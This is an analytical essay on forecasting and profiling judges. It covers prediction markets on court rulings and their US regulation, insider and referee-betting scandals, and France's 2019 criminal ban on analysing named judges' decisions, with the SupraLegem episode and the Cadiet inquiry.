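The 50% could come from profiles of the nine justices. Suppose their past votes make three of them almost certain to support the petitioner and four almost certain not to. The petitioner then needs the votes of both remaining justices, and the profiles give each a 71% chance of supporting the petitioner. The petitioner's chance of winning is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, if the two vote independently, and 71% if they always vote together. But if they vote independently and one is really only 50% likely to support the petitioner, the chance is about 35%, so the market price was right and the trader has no expected profit.

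When a single trial judge decides, the judge's grant rate is already a forecast, with the usual problems of small samples and case mix.

### From a prediction game to real money

In 2006 Miriam Cherry and Robert Rogers proposed a market on Supreme Court decisions, but nobody built it. FantasySCOTUS opened three years later as a game played for points instead of money. In its first term, players made over 11,000 predictions on 81 cases. The most active players got almost 65% of cases right, about what you would get over the long run by always picking the petitioner, though later crowds did better.

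Real-money trading developed mainly on two platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket. According to AIBM, a research institute that studies men and boys, Kalshi received a federal licence in 2020, becoming the first exchange dedicated to such contracts, and in 2024 won a court case that allowed contracts on elections. The government dropped its appeal in May 2025 (Mayer Brown, *The Odds Are In*, 2026). Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, paid a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 for operating without registration and had to wind down some US markets. It has since won approval to reach Americans through brokers. Both platforms list contracts on court rulings, interest rates and government approvals.

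The tariffs case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, drew the largest betting market on a legal outcome up to early 2026. Kalshi and Polymarket each opened a contract on it on September 2, 2025, and people traded more than $10 million in all. On the morning of the hearing, traders put the government's chance of winning at about 40%. That fell to 18% while the government's lawyer was still speaking and settled at around 25%. The government lost in February 2026.

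That result fits a forecast of 25%, but it fits 40% almost as well. An analyst would need about 80 cases with an outcome priced at 25% to tell whether those outcomes happen 25% of the time rather than 35%, and the Court decides fewer cases than that in a term. The prices hardly moved when either side filed its briefs. Traders may have ignored the briefs, or the briefs may have contained no surprises.

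Rulings also fit awkwardly into contracts that must settle as yes or no. The Court can uphold part of a policy, or send a case back on a procedural point without deciding the main question. The contract's drafter has to define a win in advance, much as a vendor has to decide how to count a partial grant.

Bets on rulings are a tiny part of prediction-market trading. Americans traded $30.8 billion on prediction markets in November 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to an analyst's estimate that Sieroty (2026) reports in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*. Kalshi accounted for $20.1 billion of that. Sport made up 58% of Kalshi's volume, down from 91% at the start of the year. At that pace, Kalshi's customers trade as much in about 20 minutes as was traded in the whole tariffs market.

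### What US law allows

The main regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and similar contracts. An exchange can certify that a new contract is lawful and list it the next business day. Since 2010 the commission has been able to prohibit contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

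On December 4, 2026 the commission approved a rule on how it will use that power. Under the rule, according to Gayed (2026) in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, a contract "involves" one of these activities only if an event in the activity determines whether the contract pays. Contracts on final scores will usually be allowed. Kalshi's lawyer, quoted by Sieroty, says the commission will treat contracts on officiating, player injuries, fights and specific actions by named participants as contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

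Court rulings, interest rate decisions and drug approvals are not on the list of sensitive activities, so the commission will not normally apply its public interest test to contracts on them. It seems odd that a contract on whether a referee will call a foul faces a special obstacle when a contract on how long a sentence a judge will impose may not. Someone could argue that a contract on a criminal verdict involves unlawful activity. The commission can add "similar" activities to the list, but its June draft (Federal Register, 2026) proposed none. Whatever a contract covers, exchanges may not list it if it is easy to manipulate, and nobody may trade it on confidential information in breach of a duty to the source.

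Courts have also not settled whether federal law displaces state gambling law. States say that sports contracts are ordinary sports bets, which most states restrict to people aged 21 or over, while prediction markets accept customers at 18. In two decisions in 2026, the federal appeal court for the western states sided with Nevada and two tribes against Kalshi. Kalshi argues that the new rule undercuts the Nevada decision and plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Other appeal courts have disagreed with the western court, and Joseph Grundfest, a former securities regulator, predicts in Stanford Law School's *Prediction Markets* that the Supreme Court, whose own rulings people can bet on in these markets, will take up the question.

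### Trading on a leaked decision

The best-informed trader is someone who already knows the outcome. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with trading on classified information about a military operation. This was the first criminal insider trading case over an event contract, according to *Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026). The authorities then pursued a Google engineer who made about $1.2 million trading contracts on the company's unreleased search rankings.

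A White House aide has admitted making more than $100,000 by betting on what President Trump would say in speeches. The aide sometimes withdrew a bet halfway through a speech if the president skipped a planned passage, according to 孙's *预测市场成华盛顿“新赌场”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kalshi noticed the trades and reported them to the CFTC.

None of these cases involved a court, but the Supreme Court had a similar scandal in 1919. Ashton Embry, a law clerk to Justice Joseph McKenna, resigned amid accusations that he had tipped off Wall Street speculators about a coming ruling on a railway company's land. Prosecutors charged him but never brought him to trial. Speculators could profit from such a leak by trading the company's shares, and prediction markets make this possible even for rulings that affect no listed company.

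Profiles do little to make leaks more likely, and good ones should make leaks less profitable. If a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, someone who knows the ruling can buy the winning side and gain 50 cents. If it costs 90 cents and market prices are accurate on average, the insider usually gains 10 cents and occasionally 90, for an average of 18. Better public forecasts push prices towards 0 or 100 cents, which leaves the insider less to gain. But an insider can also point to a respectable model of the judge as an innocent explanation for the bet.

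### Pressure and bribes

A trader who buys a million contracts at 35 cents gains $650,000 if the decision goes the trader's way and loses $350,000 if it doesn't. This gives the trader a motive to threaten or bribe the person who decides. Litigants have always had such a motive, often a stronger one. The importers who challenged the tariffs had far more at stake than everyone who bet on the case.

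But the court knows who the litigants are, and litigants who are caught risk losing their case. Bettors can be strangers to everyone involved, and they can gain a financial interest in any ruling on which an exchange offers a contract.

When one person decides, a bettor who wants to apply pressure already knows whom to approach. On a panel, a profile shows which members to approach, which in the example above means the two uncertain justices. Profiles therefore worsen the problem of pressure more than the problem of leaks. The effect is probably small while the markets are small, because a bettor cannot place a very large bet in a market with $10 million of total trading without moving the price against themselves.

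### Damage to confidence

Betting can damage trust in a court even if nobody cheats. When someone profits from a surprising ruling, people who lost money may suspect a fix, and the judge cannot easily prove otherwise. Written reasons help, since readers can see whether the ruling makes sense.

Profiles can worsen this suspicion because they make unusual rulings stand out. If a strict judge gives a lenient sentence, a bettor who relied on the judge's past rulings may suspect corruption. But a long record can also protect the judge if it shows earlier surprises like it.

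### Referees and the people who bet on them

Sports leagues have dealt with all three harms for much longer than courts. The NBA names the referees for each basketball game on the morning of the game, and football's English Premier League names them days ahead. Betting websites tabulate how many fouls or cards each referee gives, how often home teams win and how many points the teams score. Bettors mostly use these figures to bet on totals, such as the number of cards in a match.

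Suppose the referees in a football league show four cards a match on average, but one has averaged five over 20 matches. A bookmaker offers even odds on that referee showing at least five cards in the next match. Under the usual statistical model for counts, the chance is 37% if the referee's true average is four and 56% if it is five, so the bet makes money on average if the record reflects the referee's true average. But the record could be luck. If the league had 20 referees who all truly averaged four, the chance that at least one would average five or more over 20 matches is nearly 30%. Moving the estimate halfway back to the league's average, to 4.5 cards, lowers the chance of winning the bet to 47%, and the bet would then lose money on average. The referee may also have been assigned more heated matches, which is another example of case mix.

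These tables probably do little harm, since a bookmaker can consult them too. The greater danger comes from referees who bet or sell information.

Tim Donaghy resigned in July 2007 after 13 seasons as an NBA referee. He had bet on games, including his own, and from December 2006 he passed tips to a professional gambler, who paid him for each correct one. He pleaded guilty to two federal charges and received a 15-month prison sentence in 2008. Prosecutors did not establish that he made false calls to win bets, and he denied doing so. ESPN journalists who compared his calls with betting patterns argued in 2019 that he had made such calls.

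Donaghy was in effect selling referee profiles. He knew which colleagues would work which games, and how they got on with particular players and coaches. At the time, the NBA kept the assignments secret until shortly before each game, which made the information more valuable. A published table of each referee's record would have given everyone part of what he sold, but not his knowledge of personal grudges.

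In October 2025 the president of the Turkish football federation announced that 371 of the 571 referees in its professional leagues had betting accounts and that 152 of them actively gambled. One had placed 18,227 bets. The federation suspended 149 referees and assistants for eight to twelve months, and in November it suspended more than 1,000 players while it investigated them. Prosecutors also had several referees and a club president arrested.

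Football's rules forbid referees from betting on football at all. A referee who bets on matches that others officiate has not necessarily fixed any, so the announcement did not show how many results were corrupt. Fans could not tell either, and this uncertainty is how betting damages confidence. Nothing in the announcement suggested that the referees had used statistics about one another.

### How leagues watch their referees

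After the Donaghy case, the NBA tightened its checks on referees and its monitoring of betting, and since 2015 it has published reviews of calls in the last two minutes of close games. Many sports bodies pay firms to look for unusual movements in betting odds. But these systems have limits. The FBI came across Donaghy while investigating organised crime, and the Turkish federation relied on state bodies' records of who held betting accounts.

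Profiles of individual referees protect the institution most clearly by helping investigators detect manipulated calls. If a referee who normally shows four cards a match shows six in ten of a season's 30 matches, the total is 140 cards instead of the usual 120. Luck would produce a gap at least that large about one season in 25. But if betting data show which ten matches attracted strange bets, investigators can compare the 60 cards in those matches with the usual 40, and luck would produce that gap only about twice in a thousand seasons. They could make neither comparison if they could not link calls to a particular referee.

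### The case for allowing the bets

The CFTC's June draft described prediction markets as a source of reliable information, because people who stand to lose money have a reason to be careful. It cited evidence that these markets often beat opinion polls. The draft also pointed out that businesses can use the contracts as insurance. A steel importer could buy contracts that pay if a tariff survives in court, and the payout would cover some of its extra costs. Shares and bonds offer no close substitute for this kind of insurance.

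The information argument is strongest for big cases, where many people hold different pieces of evidence, and weakest for small ones. It also depends on outsiders having relevant information. The CFTC counts it against a contract if only insiders know anything about the event and the law forbids them to trade. Profiles of judges help because past rulings give outsiders a basis for a forecast.

The commission argued that traders cannot make meaningful forecasts of a referee's calls. That seems right for whether a referee will award a penalty in the next minute, but traders do seem able to forecast how many cards a referee will show in a match. The draft did not treat whole-game statistics as officiating outcomes, so a contract on total cards might be allowed even though every card is a referee's decision. The commission's stronger reason for disfavouring contracts on officiating was the risk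 of improper contact between bettors and officials.

Supporters also argue that markets expose wrongdoing. Kalshi caught the White House aide because the trades left a record, whereas a leak to a friend leaves none. Some supporters would let insiders trade, since their trades make prices accurate sooner. Macey and Enriques argue more cautiously that the reasons for strict insider trading rules in share markets do not automatically apply to prediction markets. One difference is that companies need investors to trust the share market to raise capital, while nobody raises capital through a contract on a ruling.

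For court decisions, though, the case for letting insiders bet is weak. The public will learn the ruling anyway, usually within weeks, so an accurate market price a few days early is of little use to anyone except traders. Judges would also have to deliberate among colleagues and clerks who could make money from what they heard.

### Barring some contracts

A regulator could prohibit contracts whose outcome depends on one person's decision. The CFTC objected to bets on referees because they depend on "a small number of discrete human decisions made by identifiable individuals", which also describes a criminal sentence or one justice's vote. A similar rule for courts would prohibit contracts on those decisions but allow contracts on the Supreme Court's ruling. Businesses would lose little, since an importer needs insurance only against the Court's ruling. One justice may still decide a close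 case, so the rule would reduce the risk of pressure on individual justices but not eliminate it.

Such a rule would not have stopped Donaghy. His tips were about which team would do better than the bookmakers' predicted margin, and the CFTC regards contracts on scores and margins as generally acceptable. It still cited his case as a reason to disfavour contracts on referees' calls.

Timing is another weakness of the June draft. Exchanges could list a contract before any review, the commission would have 90 days to decide, and an exchange could refuse a request to suspend trading in the meantime. A contract on tonight's game would pay out long before the deadline. Trading in prohibited contracts may also move abroad. The master sergeant had traded on a platform that was not registered with the CFTC, so a stricter list of approved contracts would not have affected those trades.

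### Barring some traders

Two House Democrats announced a bill on November 30, 2026 that would bar the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from prediction markets. The bill had no official number when Tupikova (2026) described it in *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*. Senior Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee have separately asked the federal courts to ban all judges from taking part in these markets (Law360's *House Dems Push To Ban Judges From Prediction Markets*).

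A ban on betting by judges is easy to justify, because a judge who bets on a case has a financial interest in it. But Embry was a clerk, and the people accused in 2026 were a soldier, an aide and an engineer. A ban aimed at leaks needs to cover clerks, secretaries and other court staff, and anyone who trades for them. Existing law covers many of these people, since prosecutors brought the 2026 cases without a new statute. A simple ban is easier to enforce, because investigators need to prove only that the person traded, not what the person knew. But a ban achieves little until someone checks the accounts, as the case of the Turkish referees showed.

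### Hiding assignments or watching trades

Publishing assignments late gives bettors less time to study or approach an official, but it also creates a secret that insiders can sell, as Donaghy did. The NBA responded to his case by naming referees earlier in the day. Late disclosure suits courts even less, because a ruling may come months after the hearing, whereas a referee's work is over in a few hours. Some US appeal courts, including the one based in Richmond, Virginia, name the judges only on the morning of the hearing, but bettors still have until the ruling to use the judges' profiles or put pressure on them.

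Surveillance interferes least with honest traders, and it is improving. From January 29, 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). An exchange could then compare its customers with a list of the people who knew about a ruling in advance. Only the court has that list, so courts and exchanges would need a sharing agreement like those the CFTC encourages between exchanges and sports leagues. Without one, an exchange could see that someone bet heavily the day before a ruling, but not that the bettor shares an address with a court clerk.

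## Why did France make profiling judges by name a crime?

American betting rules restrict bets or the people who place them, but not the profiling of judges, which France restricted in 2019. The French parliament had decided that courts should publish their judgments online in bulk, and later that judges' names should normally stay in them. Anyone with a computer could then count a judge's rulings, and only a rule for the people who reuse the judgments could prevent that.

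### Open data without a decision on names

France has two systems of courts. The administrative courts, headed by the Conseil d'État, hear disputes with the state. The ordinary courts, headed by the Cour de cassation, hear civil and criminal cases. For a long time the public could read only a small selection of their decisions. In 2017 Légifrance, the government's legal website, was adding about 40,000 a year, while the courts made several million.

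The Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 required France's administrative and judicial courts to make their decisions available to the public free of charge. Publication had to respect the privacy of the people concerned, and the risk of re-identification had to be assessed first. The act left the details to a later decree.

The act did not mention judges' names, and nobody raised them in the parliamentary debates on these provisions, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *L'open data des décisions de justice* (2017). The USM, a union of ordinary judges, later complained that nobody had consulted the unions or studied the likely effects. Lawyers therefore had only the act's wording to interpret. It protected the privacy of people "concerned" by a judgment, which does not seem to include the judge, but its clause on re-identification referred to people in general, and some experts took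 that to include judges.

### SupraLegem

In the same year, Michaël Benesty, a tax lawyer, was writing software in his spare time to find the rare cases that the French tax authorities had lost. He then used it to test rumours that administrative judges treated immigration cases unevenly. In many of these cases, a judge decides whether to cancel an order to leave France issued by a prefect, the government's local representative. In *How a Side Project Became a Crime (in France)*, published online under the name pommedeterresautee, he recalls finding that judges differed greatly, and that the differences were stable from year to year.

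Benesty and a friend, a machine-learning engineer at Google, put the results on a free website called SupraLegem, with the judges' names. Visitors could click through to the judgments and check the counts. He says he had sent his slides to the Conseil d'État beforehand and heard nothing, because the court's browser could not open them. Complaints arrived within hours. Some judges argued that exposing the differences threatened their independence, while others accepted that the data showed something but disliked seeing individuals named. Benesty's employer, Deloitte, did not want to be drawn into the controversy, and Google asked his friend who owned the code and about the risk to the company's reputation. The two men closed the site.

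This is one party's account, and it does not settle whether the differences came from the judges or from their cases. Benesty writes that such differences might point to a systemic problem if they persisted after accounting for the kinds of cases each judge heard, so the published rates alone did not show one. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the rates were stable over several years, but the judges may have consistently heard different kinds of cases, such as one judge regularly handling the urgent appeals of people in detention.

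He also insists that he was testing whether judges applied the law consistently, not rating them. But the SJA, a union of administrative judges, told the justice ministry that the site caricatured each judge as "for" or "against" foreigners. Both descriptions can be accurate, because readers can sort a table of each named judge's rejection rate into a ranking.

Immigration cases made it easy to profile judges by name because a single judge decides many of them. French judges often sit in panels, which deliberate in secret and publish no dissents, so their judgments don't reveal how any one member voted.

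### What judges told the Cadiet inquiry

In May 2017 the justice minister asked Loïc Cadiet, a law professor, to work out how to apply the 2016 act. His group included members of both court systems, the bar and the CNIL, France's data protection authority. It delivered its report that November. None of the twenty recommendations dealt with judges' names, because the members could not agree. The table gives the positions that unions and official bodies put to the group.

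| Body | Should published judgments show judges' names? |
|---|---|
| SJA (union of administrative judges) | No |
| USMA (union of administrative judges) | No |
| USM (union of ordinary judges) | No |
| Syndicat de la magistrature (union of ordinary judges) | Yes |
| Vice-president of the Conseil d'État | No |
| First president of the Cour de cassation | Yes |
| Heads of the appeal courts | Yes |
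| Heads of the main trial courts | Yes, by a majority |
| Chief prosecutors at the appeal courts | No, by a narrow majority |
| Prosecutors at the trial courts | No |
| National bar council | Yes |

All three voices from the administrative courts opposed publishing names. SupraLegem had counted only administrative judges' decisions, which may help to explain this.

The USM called removing judges' names indispensable. It expected lawyers, journalists, superiors and even the government to compare judges and put pressure on them, which could affect their careers. It thought judges might give less detailed reasons to avoid exposing themselves. It also rejected replacing each name with a code, because judges in a small court could still be identified. The SJA predicted that litigants would ask judges to step aside more often, and that a court president might have to move a judge they repeatedly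 targeted. It worried that even a "like" on Facebook could end up in a profile.

The USMA was more supportive of open data, since citizens have a right to know how courts work and judges could compare their own rulings with others'. But it wanted the names of judges and clerks removed, both for their safety and because it thought statistics on immigration cases had stigmatised judges.

The Syndicat de la magistrature opposed removing judges' names on principle and told the group that judges must not hide. It cited Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold every public official to account. It noted that until 2012 a judge could hear an urgent case at home if the doors were open, and said that attacks on judges and attempts to profile them were not new. It proposed instead to strengthen judges' independence by changing how the state appoints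 them and allocates their cases, and by having panels decide more cases.

French courts rule "in the name of the French people", and both sides of the debate over publishing judges' names appealed to that phrase. Supporters inferred that the people may know who is ruling in their name, while opponents inferred that the judge speaks for an institution, so the individual's identity doesn't matter. François Paychère, a judge from Geneva, found it inconceivable to hide the names, but voters elect judges in Switzerland. He and a French colleague who urged caution agreed that whether to publish names depends partly on how a country chooses its judges.

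Opponents of publishing judges' names often cited safety, and judges have been seriously threatened and even murdered. But the first president of the Cour de cassation thought the danger arises mainly when judges meet litigants face to face. The trial court prosecutors wanted the names removed, but they also gave safety little weight because most attackers have some connection with the case.

The prosecutors feared statistics that looked objective but were not. They imagined fathers' associations listing the judges who seldom let children live with their fathers. They also reported that some people-smuggling networks planned operations according to which judge was on duty. This is their most alarming example, but the smugglers did it without analytics and seem unlikely to obey a rule about data.

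Supporters of publishing judges' names replied that software would identify many judges anyway and official data would let people check private rankings. The strongest counterargument was that a court can add names to its database later but cannot recall names that others have already copied. Cadiet, speaking only for himself, advised caution.

Benesty also gave evidence, but it helped the opponents of publishing judges' names, who quoted him. He told the group that the names had no technical use and exposed judges to pressure, and that differences between judges should be known inside a court but not outside it. He was only partly right about technical use, because comparing judges still requires at least a code that links each one's decisions. In a later post, *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee writes that the inquiry "called out the core danger plainly". However, the passage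 on profiling is part of the case for removing names, which the Ministère de la Justice's report presents alongside the case for keeping them.

### From hiding names to punishing their use

In October 2017, without waiting for the inquiry, the Senate passed a bill by Senator Philippe Bas that would have required judgments to be published in a way that prevented any risk of re-identifying the judges, lawyers, parties or anyone else mentioned in them. The government's 2018 justice bill, as it left the National Assembly's law committee, would instead leave the names of judges and clerks visible in principle.

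Two deputies had already suggested in committee how to publish the names without allowing rankings. Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement n° CL721*, proposed a ban on reusing judges' names taken from administrative decisions, and *Amendement n° CL725* (2018) applied the same rule to the ordinary courts. The deputies argued that judges act as public authorities and so cannot cite their private lives to have their names removed. But they considered the rating of judges a real threat that had already appeared, and they objected to its methods, such as relying on few decisions or ignoring judges' specialisms.

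Their amendments contained no penalty and did not cover clerks, but they would have banned every reuse of a judge's name. Read literally, they could have stopped a newspaper from copying a judge's name from a published judgment. The first amendment lapsed, and the sponsors withdrew the second.

Twelve days later, deputies from the governing party proposed the version that the Assembly adopted. *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) narrowed the ban to particular kinds of reuse, extended its protection to clerks and added a criminal penalty. The heads of the trial courts had asked for something similar a year earlier. Most of them wanted the names published, and all wanted protection against what others might do with them.

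According to the amendment's explanatory note, the aim was to avoid a ranking of judges and clerks that would let people say that "one judge is more repressive than another", or that a judge sides with women more often than with men. The second example is a strange choice. Such a figure would be unfair to the judge if it came from a handful of cases, but the rule also bans it when it holds up across hundreds of similar cases. It would then be evidence of sex discrimination, and the people losing those cases would have good reason to want it.

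### The rule, phrase by phrase

The ban became part of Article 33 of the justice reform of 23 March 2019. France has two court systems, so the ban and its penalty appear in two codes, at Article L. 10 of the Code of Administrative Justice and Article L. 111-13 of the Code of Judicial Organisation.

| French | English | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *données d'identité* | identity data | Above all the name |
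| *des magistrats et des membres du greffe* | of magistrates and members of the court registry | In French usage *magistrats* includes prosecutors as well as judges, and the registry is the clerks' office |
| *réutilisation* | reuse | Using published information for a further purpose (publishing the judgment, name included, remains lawful) |
| *ayant pour objet ou pour effet* | with the purpose or effect | Results count as well as intentions |
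| *d'évaluer, d'analyser, de comparer ou de prédire* | of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting | Describing past decisions as well as forecasting the next one |
| *leurs pratiques professionnelles réelles ou supposées* | their real or supposed professional practices | Accurate profiles and mistaken ones |

The amendment had referred to *fonctionnaires de greffe*, clerks who are civil servants. The final text refers to members of the registry, which would include commercial court clerks, who are not civil servants.

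"Purpose or effect" is the most demanding phrase. It resembles a 2015 notice in which the CNIL and other public bodies told people reusing public data not to do anything with the purpose or effect of re-identifying someone. Applied to judges, the phrase covers a site like SupraLegem even if its founder never meant to rate anyone. It also makes it harder to know in advance what the law forbids. A researcher studying evictions might not be thinking about judges, yet publish a table that lets readers compare two of them. But French law generally requires intent for an offence this serious, so a court might read "effect" narrowly.

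Because the ban covers both "real" and "supposed" practices, accuracy is no defence. In defamation, by contrast, a person can often escape liability by proving that a statement is true. The four verbs cover describing and predicting, but not the conduct that does the harm. A litigant who acts on a profile, for instance by filing in a different court, commits no offence by doing so.

The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Terlier and colleagues borrowed it from Article 226-18 of the Penal Code, which punishes people who collect personal data unfairly. Courts may add further penalties, and sanctions under the 1978 data protection act remain available. French law classes the offence as a *délit*, the middle of three categories, rather than a *crime*, the category for graver offences such as murder.

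The penalty is modelled on the offence of collecting personal data unfairly, which is odd because the state publishes judges' names and nobody needs to collect them unfairly. The maximum fine is also high compared with those for breaking other French limits on publication, which Cadiet's group listed in a 2017 annex. Identifying a sexual assault victim without the victim's consent, or a police officer whose work requires anonymity, carried a fine of €15,000, a twentieth of the maximum for profiling a judge. The drafters probably adopted the standard penalty for data offences without comparing judges with victims, but the difference still needs a justification.

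### The Constitutional Council's review

France's Constitutional Council can examine a law before it takes effect if enough members of parliament ask. On 21 March 2019, in decision 2019-778 DC, it ruled on the justice reform that contained the ban. One group of deputies had argued that the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial, because using judges' names to detect their practices would improve everyone's knowledge of the case law and so make litigants more equal.

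The Council said that lawmakers wanted to stop people from processing personal data to profile court professionals based on their decisions. Such profiling could lead to pressure, or to strategies for choosing a court, that could impair the functioning of justice. The Council concluded that the ban did not create an unjustified distinction between litigants or upset the balance between the parties that a fair procedure requires.

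That answers part of the challenge. The ban treats litigants equally in form, since none of them may build a profile. But the deputies were concerned that people who appear before different judges are already treated unequally, and the Council did not discuss whether profiles might reveal this.

Some litigants can also do without profiles more easily than others. In an immigration case the opponent is the prefect, whose office appears before the same judges repeatedly and can learn their habits from its own files, while the person facing removal may see a judge only once. Cadiet's group had warned of a related problem, that public authorities with access to full, unredacted judgments could gain a structural advantage as parties in the administrative courts.

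The Council's review was also narrow. The deputies challenged the ban on grounds of equality and fair trial, and invoked freedom of expression only against a different provision, on obtaining copies of judgments. The Council declared that the ban violated no other constitutional requirement, but gave no reasons concerning freedom of expression. It reviewed another provision of the same article more strictly. Parliament had wanted third parties to receive only the outcome, without the reasoning, of judgments that followed a private hearing. The Council struck this down because the restriction applied automatically, even where privacy did not require it. It could have asked similarly whether the profiling ban needed to cover accurate research as well as crude rankings.

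The Council expressly approved only the first sentence of the rule, which contains the prohibition, and not the second, which sets the penalty. In France a defendant can ask the Council to review a law in force, though not normally a provision it has already approved. Someone on trial for profiling a judge could therefore probably still argue that five years in prison is disproportionate.

### Did the aim require a crime?

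The Council named two dangers, tactical choice of court and pressure on judges. The ban only partly addresses the first, because someone deciding between two courts needs to know how each court tends to rule, and statistics on whole courts remain legal. A judge's name adds useful information only when the litigant can also predict which judge will hear the case. In 2017, the council representing the clerks of the commercial courts asked whether published decisions should hide the names of the courts as well, since companies could use them to find the most favourable one.

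The ban is better suited to the second danger. People can use a table that makes one judge look like an outlier to campaign against that judge, even if its authors later withdraw it, as happened with the American ranking of "most discriminatory" judges. But most threats follow a single ruling, and a ban on statistics does nothing about those.

Parliament could have removed judges' names from judgments, as the Senate wished, instead of creating a crime. But readers would then not have known who wrote a judgment, and software could have restored many of the names. Parliament could also have regulated the quality of predictive tools. Cadiet's group recommended that the tools disclose their algorithms, that public authorities supervise them lightly and that an independent body certify them. Such rules would have addressed Forteza and Belhamiti's complaint about bad methods more directly than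 a ban does, but they would not have reassured the USM, because even an accurate ranking can put pressure on a judge.

A third option was to rely on existing law. The Ministère de la Justice's report described civil damages, the data offences already in the Penal Code and the CNIL's fines as effective enough to protect personal data in judgments. But that assessment concerned personal data in general, and Forteza and Belhamiti themselves accepted that a judge's name in a public judgment is a weak basis for a privacy claim. Without a specific prohibition, a careful ranking of judges might well have been lawful.

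So the compromise needed a new rule, but not necessarily prison. The best argument for a severe penalty is that a ranking spreads before any court can act, and that a small fine would not deter a well-funded company. The SupraLegem case offers little support for this argument. The site had no revenue, and it closed before the ban existed, after protests and awkward questions from two employers. This suggests that hobbyists give way easily, but it is not evidence of how a large legal publisher would have behaved.

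The choice to protect clerks as well as judges is harder to defend, because clerks do not decide cases and there is little in their records to predict. The CFDT, a union that represents court staff, had sensibly argued for treating the two alike because an angry litigant might blame the clerk if published decisions named only the clerk. That reason largely disappeared once parliament kept both names visible, though clerks still had general fears for their safety.

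Lawyers received no such protection, and their national council did not want it. In February 2017 the council voted to keep lawyers' names in published judgments, and that May the Cour de cassation allowed websites to compare and rate lawyers. Clients choose their lawyers and benefit from comparing them, which is a fair reason to treat lawyers differently from judges. But rankings can also do harm, because a lawyer who wants a good success rate may turn away people with difficult cases.

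Doctors are a closer comparison to judges, because the public depends on their judgement and statistics about it can mislead. When France opened its health data in 2016, it protected doctors by withholding most of the information that would show how they work individually, instead of punishing people for using it. It could not easily do the same for judges once parliament had decided to show their names.

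The rule covers only *magistrats* and members of a registry, so it does not protect the prefects who make the original decisions in immigration cases. It bars a website from ranking judges by how often they cancel orders to leave France, but not from ranking prefects by how often judges cancel their orders.

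## What has the French ban stopped, and what does it still allow?

A 2019 reform in France made it a crime to reuse the identity data of a judge or clerk with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how that person works. English-language accounts often describe the ban more broadly, as in the title of McCann FitzGerald's summary, *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*. Anyone in France may still count rulings, compare courts and forecast outcomes, and the state supplies the material. By July 2025 its Judilibre database held about 1.3 million decisions of the ordinary courts, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), and the state expects eventually to publish nearly 2 million a year.

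A working group chaired by Daniel Ludet, a retired judge of the Cour de cassation, wrote that report after hearing more than 60 people. It learned of no prosecution in the ban's first six years, so criminal courts had not yet settled what the offence covers. The answers below are based on the ban's wording, and a court could disagree with them.

| Use | Likely answer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper names a judge and criticises one ruling | Lawful | Whether it may add figures on the judge's earlier rulings |
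| A website ranks named judges by how often they side with tenants | Illegal | Almost none |
| A law firm keeps a private spreadsheet on local judges | Illegal if it draws on published judgments | Whether a lawyer's notes on her own cases count as reuse |
| A company publishes success rates for a court or chamber | Lawful | Courts where one judge makes nearly all the rulings |
| A researcher compares judges under code names | Probably lawful | Whether readers can work out who is who |
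| A foreign company sells profiles of French judges | Illegal | Whether France could enforce the ban |

### Where the line is unclear

A newspaper can safely criticise a single ruling because the ban covers a judge's "practices", which suggests habits rather than one decision. A reporter who attended the hearing also knows the judge's name without taking it from a database. The paper risks breaking the ban if it looks up the judge's last 30 eviction rulings and reports that tenants lost 27, because that is an analysis of a named judge's practices, even if every figure is correct. It could then defend itself under the European Convention on Human Rights, since French courts can refuse to convict when a penalty would restrict free expression too much. This defence would be stronger for an investigation into suspected misconduct than for a league table of judges.

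Litigants who suspect bias face a similar problem. The president of the bar that pleads before France's highest courts told the Ludet group that lawyers may legitimately want to know about a judge's career to assess impartiality. Reading about a career is lawful, but counting the judge's rulings to support a request for recusal seems to be the kind of analysis the ban prohibits. The litigant could still invoke the right to a fair trial.

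The ban has no exception for private use, so a law firm's spreadsheet profiling judges is illegal even if nobody outside the firm sees it. The Ludet group went further and described ordinary internet searches as the first step in profiling. A court would probably not convict a lawyer for looking up a judge's name before a hearing, because French courts must interpret criminal offences strictly. The ban probably doesn't cover a lawyer's memories of her own hearings either, because it prohibits "reuse", which in French law refers to information that a public body holds. It is less clear whether a firm could legally run software over every judgment it had received in 20 years.

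French criminal law covers online offences against people who live in France, so a foreign seller could not escape it by keeping its computers elsewhere. But the group considered the ban ineffective in practice against people who act from abroad. A company with no staff or assets in France has little to fear, but a French firm that bought its profiles would risk prosecution. So would a lawyer who asked an AI agent to download a judge's rulings and count them. It is less clear whether the agent's developer would also be liable.

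Statistics on a whole court can also amount to a profile of one person. Zambrano's *The Judge Variable* includes 372 custody rulings from the appeal court in Réunion, and the same judge presided over 360 of them. Children went to live with their fathers in 24.5% of the court's rulings and 25.3% of the judge's. One judge presided over 92% of the rulings in Besançon, and another over 85% in Grenoble. Publishing figures for these courts would not reuse any names, so the ban should not apply. A court could decide otherwise only by treating the combination of place, date and subject as identity data.

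### Zambrano's code names

Zambrano designed his study to comply with the ban. He split each judgment into the part that names the judges and the part that gives the outcome, and processed the two separately, so no real name ever appeared beside an outcome. He first replaced each name with a seven-letter French word, such as "Anatole" or "Gargote". A language model then extracted the outcome, and he used the judgment's file name to link the outcome to the code word.

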